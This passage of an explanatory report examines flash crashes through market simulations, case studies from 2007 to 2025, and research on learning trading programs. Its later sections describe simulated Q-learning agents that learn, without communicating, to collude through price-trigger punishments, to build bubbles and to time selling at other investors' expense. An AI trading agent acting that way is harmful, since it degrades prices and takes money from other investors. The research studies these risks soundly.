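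Four of the Bank's researchers combined withdrawal with automatic selling in the Bank of England's *The deeds of speed* (2018), a staff working paper. Their simulated market has five traders:

- A fast market maker with little capital.
- A slow market maker with more capital.
- A fundamental trader.
- A momentum trader, which stands for trend followers, stop-loss orders and option hedging.
- A noise trader.

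Both market makers post smaller orders after large price moves. The momentum trader's orders grow with the recent percentage change in price, but shrink as the trader approaches a limit on its holdings. That limit is one reason its selling cannot continue indefinitely.

The researchers fitted the model to pound-dollar prices from the first week of October 2016, on a platform that handled perhaps 5% to 10% of immediate-delivery trading in the pound. About half of the simulated days matched the real data on all eight statistical measures they chose, including volatility and the frequency of extreme moves.

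Prices stayed stable in the original version, even though some traders sold as prices fell and others withdrew. The researchers then made the fast market maker and the momentum trader act more often, and flash crashes appeared. In one example, the noise trader made a large sale, and the fast market maker lowered its prices and withdrew most of its orders. The momentum trader sold because the price had fallen, and the slow market maker bought from it at lower and lower prices. The fall ended when the fundamental trader began to buy.

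Large crashes occurred only when both fast traders, the momentum trader and the market maker, were sped up. A large first sale was not enough to cause a crash. This fits treating g as a product, because the momentum trader determines how much selling follows a fall and the market maker affects how far each sale moves the price.

The simulated traders never change their rules, even when those rules lose money. The Bank of England researchers acknowledge that real traders might behave differently if conditions or regulations changed.

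### How a fall reaches other markets

Arbitrage usually spreads a fall across markets, so that no single market falls as far. Suppose E-minis fall by 2% while the shares in the index don't move. Arbitrageurs buy E-minis and sell the shares until the prices line up. If equal orders move both markets equally far, both end up 1% lower. If the share market is four times as deep, so that the same order moves it a quarter as far, both end up 0.4% lower.

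The smaller fall can still be dangerous if it sets off stop-loss orders or withdrawals among the shares. Arbitrage can also connect assets that have no direct link. Paulin and colleagues describe a 2015 simulation by Torii and others in which a fall in one asset reached another through a futures contract on an index that included both.

A fall can also spread through common ownership, the main subject of Paulin et al. Their simulated market includes funds that invest with borrowed money. A bank limits each fund's leverage, the ratio of its debt to its own capital. Losses reduce capital but not debt, so leverage rises as prices fall.

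For example, a fund with $10 million of capital borrows $90 million and buys assets worth $100 million. Its leverage, debt divided by capital, is 9. If prices fall by 2%, its assets are worth $98 million and its capital falls to $8 million, but it still owes $90 million, so its leverage rises to 11.25. To bring leverage back to 9, it has to sell $18 million of assets and use the proceeds to cut its debt to $72 million. A 2% fall has forced it to sell about 18% of what it owns, even before its own sales push prices down.

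In the model, such a fund sells all its assets at once, including any whose prices had not fallen. Other funds that own those assets lose money and may have to sell too. Each asset has its own order book, so the effect on prices depends on how other traders respond. Most earlier models of contagion between funds used a fixed formula for price impact instead.

The danger depended strongly on how much the funds had borrowed, how quickly they had to sell, and which assets they had in common. When funds' holdings overlapped heavily, spreading their money over more assets had no consistent effect on the speed of contagion. More overlap sometimes made the system safer, which surprised the researchers. This may be because when funds crowd into a few assets, the other assets have fewer common owners through which a fall could spread.

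The model makes contagion easier than it might be in reality, because its funds have no spare cash and sell aggressively as soon as they pass the limit. But it also leaves out options and index futures, which would connect the assets directly, and this makes contagion harder. Its results are most useful for comparing arrangements within the model, and they don't estimate how likely contagion is in a real market.

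### Is speed to blame?

The clearest simulated evidence that fast traders can cause flash crashes comes from Jacob Leal, Napoletano and colleagues (2014), in *Rock around the Clock*. They compared a market of 10,000 slow traders with one that also had 100 fast traders. They ran each market 50 times, for 1,200 one-minute sessions per run, and counted a flash crash whenever the price fell by at least 5% and recovered within 30 minutes. The market with fast traders averaged 8.8 flash crashes per run, while the market without them had none.

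This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of speed, because the fast traders also followed different rules. The slow traders acted on a regular schedule and switched between following trends and trading on value, depending on which had been more profitable. Each fast trader acted only when the last price change had exceeded its own threshold, and then bought or sold at random.

Jacob Leal and colleagues trace the crashes to three conditions that occurred together: a wide gap between bids and asks, fast traders mostly selling, and slow traders mostly buying. Fast traders could end up on the same side by chance when few of them were active. The chance that all of them sell is one in 16 if four are active, and about one in a million if 20 are.

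No fast trader in this model sells in response to a price fall, but the momentum trader in the Bank of England model does. Both models reproduce features of real prices, such as periods of high volatility and frequent extreme moves, so doing so cannot show which mechanism causes real crashes.

The Bank's model provides better evidence about speed because its researchers changed how often the fast traders acted but kept those traders' rules the same. Crashes became more common as the speed gap between these traders and the others widened. The researchers regard this as tentative evidence that the growth of high-frequency trading has led to more flash crashes.

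Even here, relative speed mattered more than absolute speed. The researchers describe the traders in the stable version as having similar speeds, but the fundamental trader, which corrected mispricing, acted about once every seven seconds, while the momentum trader, which chased trends, acted about once every 33 seconds. Similarly, when Gao and colleagues let fundamental traders act as often as market makers, their simulated version of the 2010 crash shrank to a small shock.

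The same team got a different result for smaller crashes. They removed the large seller, reduced the number of market makers, and added traders that occasionally sent a burst of orders in one direction. Inventory limits affected how often these crashes happened and how deep they were, but the speed of fundamental traders made no obvious difference to either.

Slow traders can also create most of these loops. The Bank of England researchers note that withdrawing in a crisis, or selling into a falling market, can be prudent for any trader, human or automated. Some crashes may not begin with a loop. Bayraktar and Munk report that the SEC attributes most very brief crashes to human error, such as mistyped orders and badly managed software.

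There is also a good case that fast traders make markets more liquid most of the time. Jacob Leal and colleagues summarise research that describes high-frequency traders as market makers who supply liquidity almost continuously and lower the cost of trading. They also help prices reflect information by connecting markets. The Bank's researchers cite a study of real trading in which about 80% of high-frequency market makers' orders waited in the order book for others to accept.

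A market maker's ability to cancel quickly helps to produce both these benefits and the crashes in the models. A market maker that can withdraw a bid before a better-informed seller trades against it risks less by bidding, so it can offer a better price. But it can also withdraw the bid when other traders most need a buyer.

In simulations by Jacob Leal and colleagues, making fast traders leave their orders in place for longer made crashes rarer but longer. When unfilled orders lasted one session, there were 8.8 crashes per run, lasting 14 minutes on average. When they lasted 20 sessions, there was one crash per run, lasting 24 minutes. Old orders stayed in the book near the crash price, so trades continued at low prices for longer. The model has no dedicated market makers, so the simulations don't test whether they would respond to such a rule by offering worse prices on ordinary days.

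## What other markets have crashed within minutes?

In the crash of 6 May 2010, regulators knew when a large sale began and could identify the account behind it. Investigators of other sudden crashes have rarely had such a clear starting point. Five of these other crashes, between 2007 and 2025, affected shares, government bonds, currencies and cryptocurrencies. The funds that lost money in 2007 used quantitative models to pick shares, and crypto exchanges close customers' positions by fixed rules. In the other three cases, the evidence comes from trading records, interviews and news reports, and does not show whether the programs followed fixed rules or had learned their behaviour.

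### Quantitative funds, August 2007

The slowest of the five crashes took days. In the week of 6 August 2007, some of the most consistently profitable hedge funds lost large sums, although the wider stock market had barely moved when the losses began. These funds used computer models to choose hundreds of shares to buy and hundreds to sell short (selling borrowed shares in the hope that their price will fall). The two sides were meant to balance, so that if the whole market rose or fell, gains on one side would offset losses on the other. Press reports put the funds' losses for the month so far at 5% to 30%.

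Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' records, so in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (2007) they calculated how a simple published strategy would have performed. Each day, the strategy buys shares that did worse than average the day before and shorts those that did better. It lost 6.85% in total on 7, 8 and 9 August, about 7.6 times the typical variation over three days, then gained 5.92% on 10 August, leaving it down only 0.43% for the week.

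Borrowing made such losses much worse. A fund that had bought $100 of shares and shorted another $100 for every $25 of its own capital would have lost about 27% of that capital in three days. Many funds reduced their positions as the losses mounted, and so missed part of the rebound.

Khandani and Lo suggest that at least one large fund quickly closed its positions, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgage-related investments. Other funds held many of the same positions because they used similar methods. The first fund's trades lowered the prices of shares the other funds owned and raised the prices of shares they had shorted. The other funds lost money on both, which started the loop of forced sales. The rebound on 10 August fits this explanation, since prices would probably not have recovered so quickly if the shares had really lost value.

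In a second paper, Khandani and Lo (2008) used records of about 805 million trades to test the same strategy over five-minute intervals. Over intervals this short, the strategy roughly imitates a market maker. The results pointed to a first burst of selling on the morning of 1 August and a longer one on 6 August, from the opening until about 1 p.m. The strategy lost money on 6 and 7 August, and Khandani and Lo think that real market makers, probably high-frequency hedge funds, responded to similar losses by withdrawing money, starting on 8 August.

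They call all of this speculative. They cannot tell from their data whether one fund was forced to sell or several managers separately decided to take less risk, unaware of how many others held the same positions. In 2007 they wrote that some people in the industry already knew what had happened, but by 2008 they doubted that even those directly involved had understood the wider situation.

### A false tweet, April 2013

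At 1:07 p.m. New York time on 23 April 2013, a post on the Associated Press news agency's Twitter account said there had been two explosions at the White House and President Obama was injured, according to the Californian broadcaster KQED. Hackers had taken over the account. The S&P 500 fell 0.93% in three minutes, briefly wiping out $136.5 billion of its value, according to Reuters' *SEC's Gallagher says agency looking into bogus AP tweet* (2013). The index recovered quickly once the Associated Press and the White House denied the story.

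More than 620,000 E-minis traded between 1:09 and 1:12 p.m., about 11% of the total for 6 May 2010, according to The Fiscal Times' *How One Phony Tweet Caused Market-Wide Chaos* (2013). Federal prosecutors later blamed the false tweet on the Syrian Electronic Army, a hacking group, in an indictment covered by The Washington Times (2018).

The trigger is therefore much clearer than how the fall spread. Some traders blamed automatic trading, according to Daily Maverick, a South African news site. But a futures broker told The Fiscal Times that all the phones had lit up and people were shouting from other desks, so humans were reacting too. Daniel Gallagher, an SEC commissioner, said the agency was looking into the episode but that he could not yet say exactly what had happened.

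Some programs may have read the tweet and sold, and others may have sold only because the price was falling. Order-level data might help separate them. Without such data, the episode is weak evidence of a feedback loop, because anyone who believed the tweet had a good reason to sell.

### US Treasuries, 15 October 2014

US government bonds, or Treasuries, trade in the most liquid government bond market in the world. On the morning of 15 October 2014, their prices shot up and came back down within minutes, the reverse of a flash crash. A bond's yield, the annual return to someone who buys it at the current price, falls when the price rises. The yield on the ten-year bond fell from 2.02% to 1.86% in about six minutes, then rose to 1.99% in the next five.

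*The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (U.S. Department of the Treasury, 2015), written by staff from five US agencies, examines orders and trades from the main electronic platforms. The only notable news that day was weak retail sales data, released at 8:30 a.m. Judging by the effect of earlier releases, the data should have lowered the yield by about 0.02 percentage points, but the yield fell by 0.11 points in 25 minutes. Many investors had bet on rising interest rates, and closing those bets may have contributed. Neither the data nor the closing of those bets explains why the sharpest move began at 9:33, an hour after the release.

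The market was already thin by then. Between 9:30 and 9:45, the depth of the order book for the ten-year bond was about a fifth of its average for that time of day. The two main groups that supplied liquidity had protected themselves in different ways. Principal trading firms, which trade their own money almost entirely by computer program, offered smaller amounts but kept their bids and asks close together. Banks widened the gap between their bids and asks, and at times offered few or no bonds.

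Principal trading firms accounted for about 74% of trading in the ten-year bond while its price was rising. As a group they bought about as much as they sold, so there is no sign that they had reached a limit on their holdings like the one high-frequency traders apparently reached in 2010. Some of their programs acted as market makers and sold as the price rose, while others bought aggressively in the same minutes.

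To see if the second group was hedging the first group's sales, the staff checked whether each aggressive purchase reduced or increased the position behind it. Most increased it, which looks more like trend following than hedging.

The rise may have ended because trading programs reacted to newly visible sell orders. Traders in the futures market can see only the ten nearest price levels on each side of the order book. At about 9:39, the rising price brought into view some large sell orders that had been placed earlier at higher prices. The price then began to fall, and most of those orders never traded. If this was not a coincidence, seeing the orders was enough to change other traders' behaviour.

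The staff found no single cause. Two large purchases of futures, worth about $300 million and $210 million, came near the start, but trades of that size were common on other days and generally did not move prices far. The staff also found no mistaken order large enough to explain the move, like the errors that Knight Capital made in 2012 and Citigroup made in 2022. A surge of cancellations had slowed the exchange's computers just beforehand, and some firms had traded with themselves more than usual, but it was unclear whether either contributed.

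### Sterling, 7 October 2016

Shortly after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, the pound fell almost 9% against the dollar in 38 seconds. A group led by staff from the Bank of England and the BIS reconstructed the fall in BIS's *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (2017):

| London time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 00:07:03 | The pound begins to fall from $1.26 |
| 00:07:11 | It reaches $1.249, after trades worth £252 million on one platform in eight seconds |
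| 00:07:13 | The *Financial Times* publishes an article about France's demands for tough Brexit talks |
| 00:07:15 | The pound reaches $1.24, and a circuit breaker pauses sterling futures in Chicago for ten seconds |
| 00:07:34 | It reaches $1.20, and several platforms run out of bids |
| 00:07:41 | It trades at $1.149, the lowest price on the main platform studied |
| 00:08 to 00:09 | It trades between $1.20 and $1.22 |

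The fall had started ten seconds before the newspaper article appeared, although early commentary blamed the article. The group found little or no hard evidence of a mistyped order or deliberate manipulation, which some traders suspected, but it could not rule out either.

The evidence is better on what made the fall worse. Dealers who had sold options on the pound needed to sell pounds as the price fell, and many clients had left stop-loss orders. The group used data from 12 of the most active banks to calculate that the two together could have required sales of up to £3.5 billion, mostly because of the options. Total trading on the two platforms it studied was smaller, at just over £2 billion between 00:05 and 00:15.

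Potential selling by dealers hedging their positions was heaviest as the pound fell through $1.24, where trading began to break down, and levelled off near the lowest prices. This fits the timing of both the collapse and the recovery. But £3.5 billion is a maximum, since dealers could delay their hedging, and much of the selling probably never took place.

The pause in Chicago may also have done harm. Some market makers use futures prices to set their own, so they might have become more cautious when those prices stopped updating. The gap between bids and asks widened sharply at that moment, but the group could not separate the effect of the pause from the effect of the fall just before it.

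Banks, principal trading firms and firms serving small investors all told the group that they had withdrawn. Their halts lasted between two and 30 minutes, and many needed a manager's approval to restart. Some staff on duty at that hour had less experience trading sterling and were allowed to take less risk. The FCA later also concluded, in *New data sheds light on sterling flash crash*, that dealers leaving the market had amplified the fall. More than a year after the crash, the FCA still could not say precisely how it began.

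The hour probably mattered. Bank of England staff compared daytime and late-night sterling trading over the preceding days. For the same increase in price swings, the gap between bids and asks widened almost seven times as much at night, although the estimate was very uncertain.

### Cryptocurrencies, 10 October 2025

On 10 October 2025, President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods, and cryptocurrency prices fell sharply. Bitcoin fell more than 10% from its high that day, and many smaller coins fell much further. Exchanges forcibly closed more than $19 billion of traders' positions within 24 hours, according to CoinGlass, which compiles figures from crypto exchanges.

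Crypto exchanges let customers take positions much larger than their deposits. Someone who deposits $1,000 to hold $10,000 of bitcoin loses the whole deposit if the price falls by 10%. The exchange's program sells the bitcoin before the price falls that far, so that the exchange doesn't lose money itself. When many customers hold similar positions, this produces the same loop of forced sales as in 2007. The fund managers took days to sell, but the exchange's program follows a fixed rule and sells within seconds.

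Prices also diverged between exchanges. USDe, a token designed to stay worth one dollar, fell to about 65 cents on Binance, the largest exchange, but stayed much closer to a dollar elsewhere. Some traders on Binance had used USDe as security for their positions, so its low price there could force those positions to close. Binance later compensated affected customers.

The tariff threat was real news, so some of the fall was probably justified. The count of forced closures shows how much selling was automatic, but not how far prices would have fallen without the forced closures.

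### What varies and what recurs

The triggers range from a hoax to a genuine policy threat, and in two cases nobody has identified one. Crashes are more likely at quiet hours but can happen at busy ones. The BIS group lists other currency crashes in thin trading, including an 8% fall in the South African rand within ten minutes in January 2016. The Treasury market, however, broke down at a time of day when trading is normally heavy, and trading stayed heavy throughout. In sterling, trading dropped during the worst moments.

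Thin liquidity and withdrawal recur in the best-documented events, those in Treasuries and sterling, and less directly in Khandani and Lo's simulations for 2007. All five events also reversed quickly, although cryptocurrencies recovered only partly. This partly reflects selection, because people call an event a flash crash when the price comes back. After Switzerland's central bank stopped holding down the franc in January 2015, the currency rose about 41% against the euro in 20 minutes and gave up more than 60% of that gain in the next 20. The central bank's decision was real news, but traders pushed the price much too far in response.

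Such breakdowns can happen without trading programs. The BIS group points out that prices also jumped and buyers disappeared in markets where people traded by phone.

| Event | Size and duration | Trigger | Likely loop | How well explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative funds, August 2007 | Simulated strategy lost 6.85% in three days, then regained most of it in one | Probably a large fund closing its positions | Forced sales by funds with similar holdings | Plausible, but from indirect academic evidence |
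| False tweet, April 2013 | S&P 500 fell 0.93% in three minutes | False report of explosions | Unclear; perhaps selling into the fall | Trigger known, spread poorly documented |
| Treasuries, October 2014 | Ten-year yield fell 0.16 points and mostly recovered within 12 minutes | Unknown | Trend following and withdrawn offers | Detailed official account, no single cause |
| Sterling, October 2016 | Almost 9% in 38 seconds, mostly reversed within minutes | Unknown | Option hedging, stop-loss orders and withdrawn offers | Good on what made it worse, not on how it began |
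| Cryptocurrencies, October 2025 | Bitcoin fell more than 10% from the day's high, then partly recovered | Tariff threat | Automatic closure of borrowed positions | Loop well understood, its share of the fall uncertain |

### Crashes that last less than a second

Far smaller and briefer crashes happen in individual shares. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), the physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues counted 18,520 sudden falls and rises in US share prices between 2006 and early 2011, or about 14 per trading day across the whole market. They counted a crash when a price fell at least ten times in a row, by more than 0.8% in total, within 1.5 seconds, and used the same thresholds for sudden rises.

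The events became much more common at durations too short for a person to react. Johnson and colleagues concluded that at these speeds markets shift to an "all-machine" regime in which crowds of programs with similar strategies act on one another's trades. They found evidence of the shift in real prices but relied on a model to explain what the programs were doing.

In *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, Golub, Keane and Poon (2012) studied the four most volatile months of roughly the same period and instead blamed US rules on routing orders between exchanges. An exchange normally can't fill an order at a worse price than the best one displayed elsewhere. A trader can avoid the delay of checking by using an "intermarket sweep order", which makes the trader responsible for also sending orders to the better prices on other exchanges. The first exchange can then fill its part immediately,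 at successively worse prices. The rules protect only the best price on each exchange, so the order may trade at poor prices while better offers remain deeper in the books elsewhere.

Suppose bids for 100 shares each are waiting at $50.00, $49.95 and so on down in five-cent steps. A sweep order to sell 1,100 shares trades at eleven prices, ending at $49.50. The price falls ten times in a row, by 1% in total, within a few thousandths of a second. This meets Johnson and colleagues' definition of a crash, although a single order caused it and no program reacted to another.

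The count therefore shows that prices can collapse too fast for people to intervene, but not that interacting programs usually cause the collapse. A single order and the reactions of other programs can also combine, because one program's sweep order does more damage if others have just cancelled their bids. Golub and colleagues also linked these events to offers that vanish quickly. Researchers would need to know whether each run of falling prices came from one trader's order or from several traders reacting to one another, and public price data don't identify traders.

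### Has an AI trading agent caused a crash?

As of early October 2026, no regulator is publicly known to have found that AI trading agents caused a market crash. This is only weak evidence that they have never contributed to one, because the official inquiries were not designed to detect whether firms used learned strategies. The staff who studied the Treasury market sorted firms into banks, other dealers, hedge funds, asset managers and principal trading firms, but a firm in any of these groups could use fixed rules, learned strategies or both. The BIS group had even less information about the traders, because its trading records were anonymous.

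## Can learning programs coordinate through prices alone?

Economists cannot tell from trading records which programs learn, so they have built simulated markets to study the ones that do. They ask whether rival programs that cannot send each other messages can still learn to compete less aggressively or to set off a crash. The evidence therefore comes from simulations, and nearly all of it concerns reinforcement learning.

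### A market with two informed programs

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) placed two AI trading agents in a repeated version of Kyle's market. In each round, a new asset trades once, pays out its value and disappears, like an option or a future on its last day. The value varies randomly around an average of 1. Both agents know the value before they trade, but the market maker and the noise traders don't.

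The market also contains "information-insensitive" investors, who ignore news and buy more the further the price falls below 1, or sell more the further it rises above 1. Dou and colleagues have in mind small investors who follow chart patterns and institutions that use the asset as a hedge. The market maker tries to keep its own position small and the price close to the asset's likely value.

In the main experiments there are so many information-insensitive investors that each unit of net buying raises the price by only about 0.002. Suppose the value is 2. Leaving noise aside, the programs' profits depend on how much each of them buys:

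| Orders | Price | Profits |
|---|---|---|
| Both buy 125, as a cartel would | 1.50 | 62.5 each |
| One buys 167, the other 125 | 1.58 | 69.4 and 52.1 |
| Both buy 167, as competitors would | 1.67 | 55.6 each |

Both programs earn more if both hold back. But if one holds back, the other can earn more still by buying 167. Dou and colleagues measure coordination by where the average profit π falls between competition and a cartel:

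Δ = (π − π_competition) / (π_cartel − π_competition)

A score of 0 means full competition and 1 means a perfect cartel. If each program in the example earned 60.8, the score would be (60.8 − 55.6) / (62.5 − 55.6), or about 0.75.

The simulated programs scored about 0.75 when noise trading was light and about 0.7 when it was heavy. In the example, even a perfect cartel earns only 12.5% more profit than traders would under competition, so a score of 0.75 meant about 10% more.

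### Learning from a table of estimates

The programs use Q-learning, which stores an estimate, called a Q-value, of how much each action will earn in each situation. A situation consists of the last round's price, the last round's value and the current value. The price can take 31 levels and each value can take ten, which makes 3,100 situations. Each program chooses among 15 order sizes in every situation, so its table holds 46,500 Q-values.

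After each round, the program updates the estimate for the order it has just placed:

new Q(s, x) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, x) + α × [π + ρ × highest Q(s′, x′)]

Here s is the situation, x is the order, π is the profit from the round and s′ is the situation that follows. The last term is the highest estimate in the table for s′. The discount factor ρ, usually 0.95, sets how much future profit counts. The learning rate α, usually 0.01, sets how far one result shifts the estimate.

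Suppose the old estimate is 1,000, the program earns 70, and the best estimate for the next situation is also 1,000. The new estimate is 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × (70 + 950), or 1,000.2. Each update reduces the weight of earlier results by 1%, so about half the weight in any estimate comes from its 69 most recent updates.

At first the programs choose almost all their orders at random, but later they nearly always choose the order with the highest estimate. With the usual settings, the programs try each order size about 1.3 million times through random exploration alone. Dou and colleagues ended a session only when neither program's strategy had changed for a million rounds. Across all their experiments, sessions lasted between 20 million and 50 billion rounds.

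Yang, a finance researcher, asked in workshop slides about the paper whether firms would train programs for so long and whether they would have enough data. If each round took one second of a 6.5-hour trading day, 20 million rounds would take more than three years and 50 billion more than 8,000. A firm could instead train its program in a simulator, since Dou and colleagues ran a full set of 1,000 sessions in at most six hours on a large computer cluster. But the program would then learn to coordinate with simulated rivals. The two programs in these experiments always trained together, so the results don't show whether programs that different firms had trained separately would coordinate in the same market.

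A real trading program might track far more than 3,100 situations, but the small table did not create the coordination. Dou and colleagues report that coordination became stronger when they let the programs see more past prices or orders. The fixed market may be a bigger limitation. The simulated asset, traders and rules stay the same for billions of rounds, whereas real conditions probably keep changing, as Yang points out.

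The programs also know each asset's true value exactly, so they can compare the last round's price with the value in that round. Someone who trades an option on its last day can make the same comparison once the option has paid out, but nobody announces the true value of a company's shares.

### Aggressive trading as punishment

When noise trading was light, the programs learned a price-trigger strategy. They switched to aggressive trading when the last price was further from 1 than gentle trading would have moved it. In the example, the price is 1.50 when both programs buy 125 and 1.58 when one buys 167 instead. A typical noise trade in this setting shifts the price by only 0.0002, so the difference is easy to detect.

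Dou and colleagues explain how trial and error can produce such a strategy, even though the programs have no model of a rival:

1. During exploration, each program faces a rival that trades at random. Aggressive orders earn more on average, so their estimates rise in every situation.
2. As exploration fades, both programs trade aggressively. Prices move far from 1, and the estimates for that situation settle at the low level that competition brings.
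3. After a moderate price, an aggressive order now leads to a round of low profits. Its estimate sinks until it is below the estimate for a gentle order, which has hardly changed.
4. Both programs switch to gentle orders after moderate prices. These orders earn more when the rival is also gentle, so their estimates rise and the habit lasts.

After an extreme price, the highest estimate still belongs to an aggressive order. This leftover from step 2 acts as the punishment.

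To test this, the researchers forced one of two trained programs to trade more aggressively for a single round. It earned more than usual and its rival earned less. In the next round, both programs traded aggressively, by about the same amount on average, and both earned less than usual.

The example suggests why this can deter a program from deviating, and why coordination stops short of a perfect cartel. Programs that score 0.75 each buy about 146 units. If one of them instead bought the most profitable amount, about 177, it would gain about 2 but then lose about 5 in a round of full competition. In a perfect cartel, a program would gain almost 8 from the best one-round deviation and lose only 7 in a round of competition.

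A second test used unexpected noise trades to move the price. A trade equal to 0.25% of a program's usual order brought no response on average. Trades equal to 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all brought aggressive trading of similar strength, which was much weaker a round later. The programs therefore responded to the price crossing a threshold, and a noise trader could set off a punishment even though neither program had stopped coordinating.

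The strongest evidence comes from a third test, in which Dou and colleagues removed the last price from the programs' inputs and the score fell to zero. The extra profit in this setting therefore depended on the price as a channel between the programs.

The scores also depended on the learning settings. They ranged from 0.2 to 0.8 across 16 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed, and 11 were 0.4 or lower. Dou and colleagues call the result robust, which is fair if it means the programs earned more than competing traders would. A score of 0.75 required a learning rate and exploration speed that suited each other, although a firm that tunes its program for profit might well find them.

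By trading less aggressively, the programs profit at other traders' expense. In the light-noise market, each program earned about 54 a round on average, and the information-insensitive investors lost about 108. Prices also became less accurate. When the value is 2, the price is 0.33 too low under competition and 0.42 too low when two programs each buy 146. Liquidity also fell. The researchers measure it by how little a noise trade adds to the market maker's position.

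This kind of coordination requires very little noise trading. Price-trigger strategies dominated only while a typical noise trade was smaller than about 3 units, or 2% of the 146 units that a program buys in the example. They also failed, at any level of noise, when there were few information-insensitive investors. In that version, which is the closest to Kyle's original market, the market maker sets the price mainly by estimating the value from the orders it receives. Informed programs therefore have to trade in small amounts to avoid revealing what they know, and noise trades drive most price changes.

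### Gentle trading by error

In the heavy-noise experiments, a typical noise trade is 100 units and shifts the price by 0.2. That is more than twice the 0.08 difference that an aggressive rival makes in the example, so a program can infer little about its rival from the last price. Dou and colleagues again forced one program to trade aggressively for a round. It earned more and its rival earned less, but in the next round both placed their usual orders. The programs still scored about 0.7, even though the rival did not punish the aggressive trading.

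They did so because Q-learning corrects the effects of good luck faster than those of bad luck. Suppose a program places an aggressive order and a large noise trade in the same direction spoils the price. The program's estimate for that order drops, so it stops choosing the order and corrects the estimate only if it tries the order again during random exploration. If luck makes the estimate too high instead, the program keeps choosing the order, and ordinary results soon lower the estimate.

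This bias is stronger for larger orders because luck affects their profits more. A typical noise trade changes the profit on a 167-unit order by about 33 and on a 125-unit order by about 25. Over time, the programs discard too many aggressive orders, which the researchers call "over-pruning". Both programs end up trading gently and earn more than they would if they competed.

Changing the settings confirms that the two routes to extra profit are different. Under light noise, coordination grew stronger as the programs gave more weight to future profits, as expected if the threat of punishment sustained it. Under heavy noise, that weight made almost no difference, but the learning rate did. Programs that learned slowly, and so averaged over more results, scored 0.1 to 0.2, while those that learned fastest scored 0.8 to 0.9.

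With more than two programs, the results only partly match the theory in the same paper. As the number of programs increased to nine, the score eventually fell under light noise but rose under heavy noise. The theory predicts a fall in both cases.

In the main experiments, both programs used the same method with the same settings. Rival firms might not do this, so Dou and colleagues also gave the programs different learning rates. Under light noise, both programs still earned more than they would have under competition, with scores between 0.3 and 0.8. Under heavy noise, a program that learned accurately took advantage of a cruder one. In the most uneven pairing, it scored about 1.2, more than its share of a cartel's profit, while its rival scored about 0.1. When both learned accurately, each scored about 0.2.

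A firm in such a market would have a strong reason to improve its program, and if its rivals did the same, most of the extra profit would disappear. Dou and colleagues think this may not happen. When their programs could set their own learning rates, they tended to settle on crude ones, which earned more for both. But in a trading firm, people usually choose the learning method, and they would notice that a better one made money. Coordination through a learning error therefore looks fragile unless firms buy similar programs from the same supplier or face the same limits on data and computing.

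### Should a learning error count as collusion?

Dou and colleagues define collusion by its results. Traders collude if together they earn more than they would by competing, and if each could gain at the others' expense in the short term by trading differently. Both the price-trigger strategies and the learning error produce collusion under this definition.

This definition is broad because it requires neither intent nor any link between one program's conduct and another's. Economists have also proposed defining collusion as high prices sustained by rewards and punishments. The price-trigger strategies meet that standard but the learning error does not, because under heavy noise a program could trade aggressively and keep the gain without any response from its rival. The programs were forgoing profit, which is better described as a shared error than as collusion.

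Investigators of a suspicious market could look for a price-trigger strategy by checking whether programs turn aggressive after unusual prices. A shared learning error would not produce that pattern. Gentle trading alone could also mean that traders were cautious or poorly informed. The strategy and the error have similar effects on other investors. Under heavy noise, the information-insensitive investors lost about 88 a round and the noise traders about 20.

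Yang also doubts that a program has "learned" a principle just because its behaviour matches economic theory. For a price-trigger strategy, the distinction may not matter much, because the punishment reduces a rival's profit whether or not the program represents it as punishment. Yang also sees some good news in the match, because policies that rely on standard theory should remain largely valid.

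Other research supports parts of the result. Yang cites a simulation by Colliard, Foucault and Lovo in which Q-learning market makers did not undercut one another's prices, so programs that do a different job from traders can also learn restraint. Dou and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations that linked pricing algorithms to higher prices. This evidence comes from a real market, but petrol stations can see their rivals' prices, while a trader has to infer a rival's orders from a price that many others also move.

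Dou and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept and acknowledge that real trading programs may not use Q-learning. However, they note that reinforcement learning, the broader family of methods that includes Q-learning, is already used in a Nasdaq order type that the SEC has approved.

### Programs that plan a bubble

In the experiments so far, coordination makes prices less accurate but doesn't cause a crash. Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, describes a more dangerous possibility, in which the learning programs also have a planning module that predicts how today's trades will change later trading conditions.

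The simulated market includes trend followers, as well as arbitrageurs who can trade against mispricing only up to a limit. Under these conditions, a few informed programs can make money by moving the price away from the asset's value and back again.

Suppose an asset is worth 100. Two programs buy together and push the price up to 104, paying 102 on average. Trend followers see the rise and buy, which lifts the price to 108. The programs then sell everything, which pushes the price back down to 104, so they receive 106 on average and gain 4 a unit. The trend followers respond to the fall by selling, and the price drops back to 100. Without trend followers, the programs would have bought and sold at the same average price of 102 and made no profit.

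Cooperation of this kind is harder to sustain than gentle trading. In the example, once the price has reached 108, each program does better by selling first, because the first seller gets 107 on average and the other gets 105. If each program predicts that the other will sell early, cooperation may break down before the bubble has grown. Dou adds that deviations are hard to punish when no large bubble forms.

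In the simulations, the programs overcame both problems without communicating. They learned more elaborate price-trigger rules that let them build bubbles and coordinate their selling. They could also sell together to push the price below the asset's value, then buy back cheaply. If that happened within minutes, it would look like a flash crash.

In the Bank of England's simulation, a momentum trader made crashes worse by following a fixed rule, and nobody had learned to exploit the feedback loop. Dou's programs learn to start the loop because they profit from it. A trader who did this deliberately could be accused of manipulation, but here the firms need not have intended it.

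The programs turned to these strategies when trend following was strong, so the danger depends on how many trend followers there are and how they respond to losses. In the example, the trend followers buy near the top and sell on the way down. Investors who repeatedly lost money this way would run out of funds or have good reason to change their rule, and the bubbles would then stop being profitable. The result is best read as a warning about markets with a steady supply of predictable trend followers. It doesn't show that planning programs have created bubbles in real markets.

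### Attacking a currency

Programs can also coordinate without seeing a price. In *AI Coordination and Self-fulfilling Financial Crises*, Yang (2024) had two Q-learning programs play a game that models an attack on a currency with a fixed exchange rate. Each program chooses whether to attack. Attacking costs 18, and a successful attack pays θ, which measures the pressure on the currency. If θ is between 0 and 100, an attack succeeds only if both programs attack.

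Suppose θ is 60. If both programs attack, each earns 60 − 18, or 42. If only one attacks, it loses 18. If neither attacks, both get nothing. Both attacking and neither attacking are stable outcomes, because neither program gains by changing its own decision alone. Theory does not predict which will happen.

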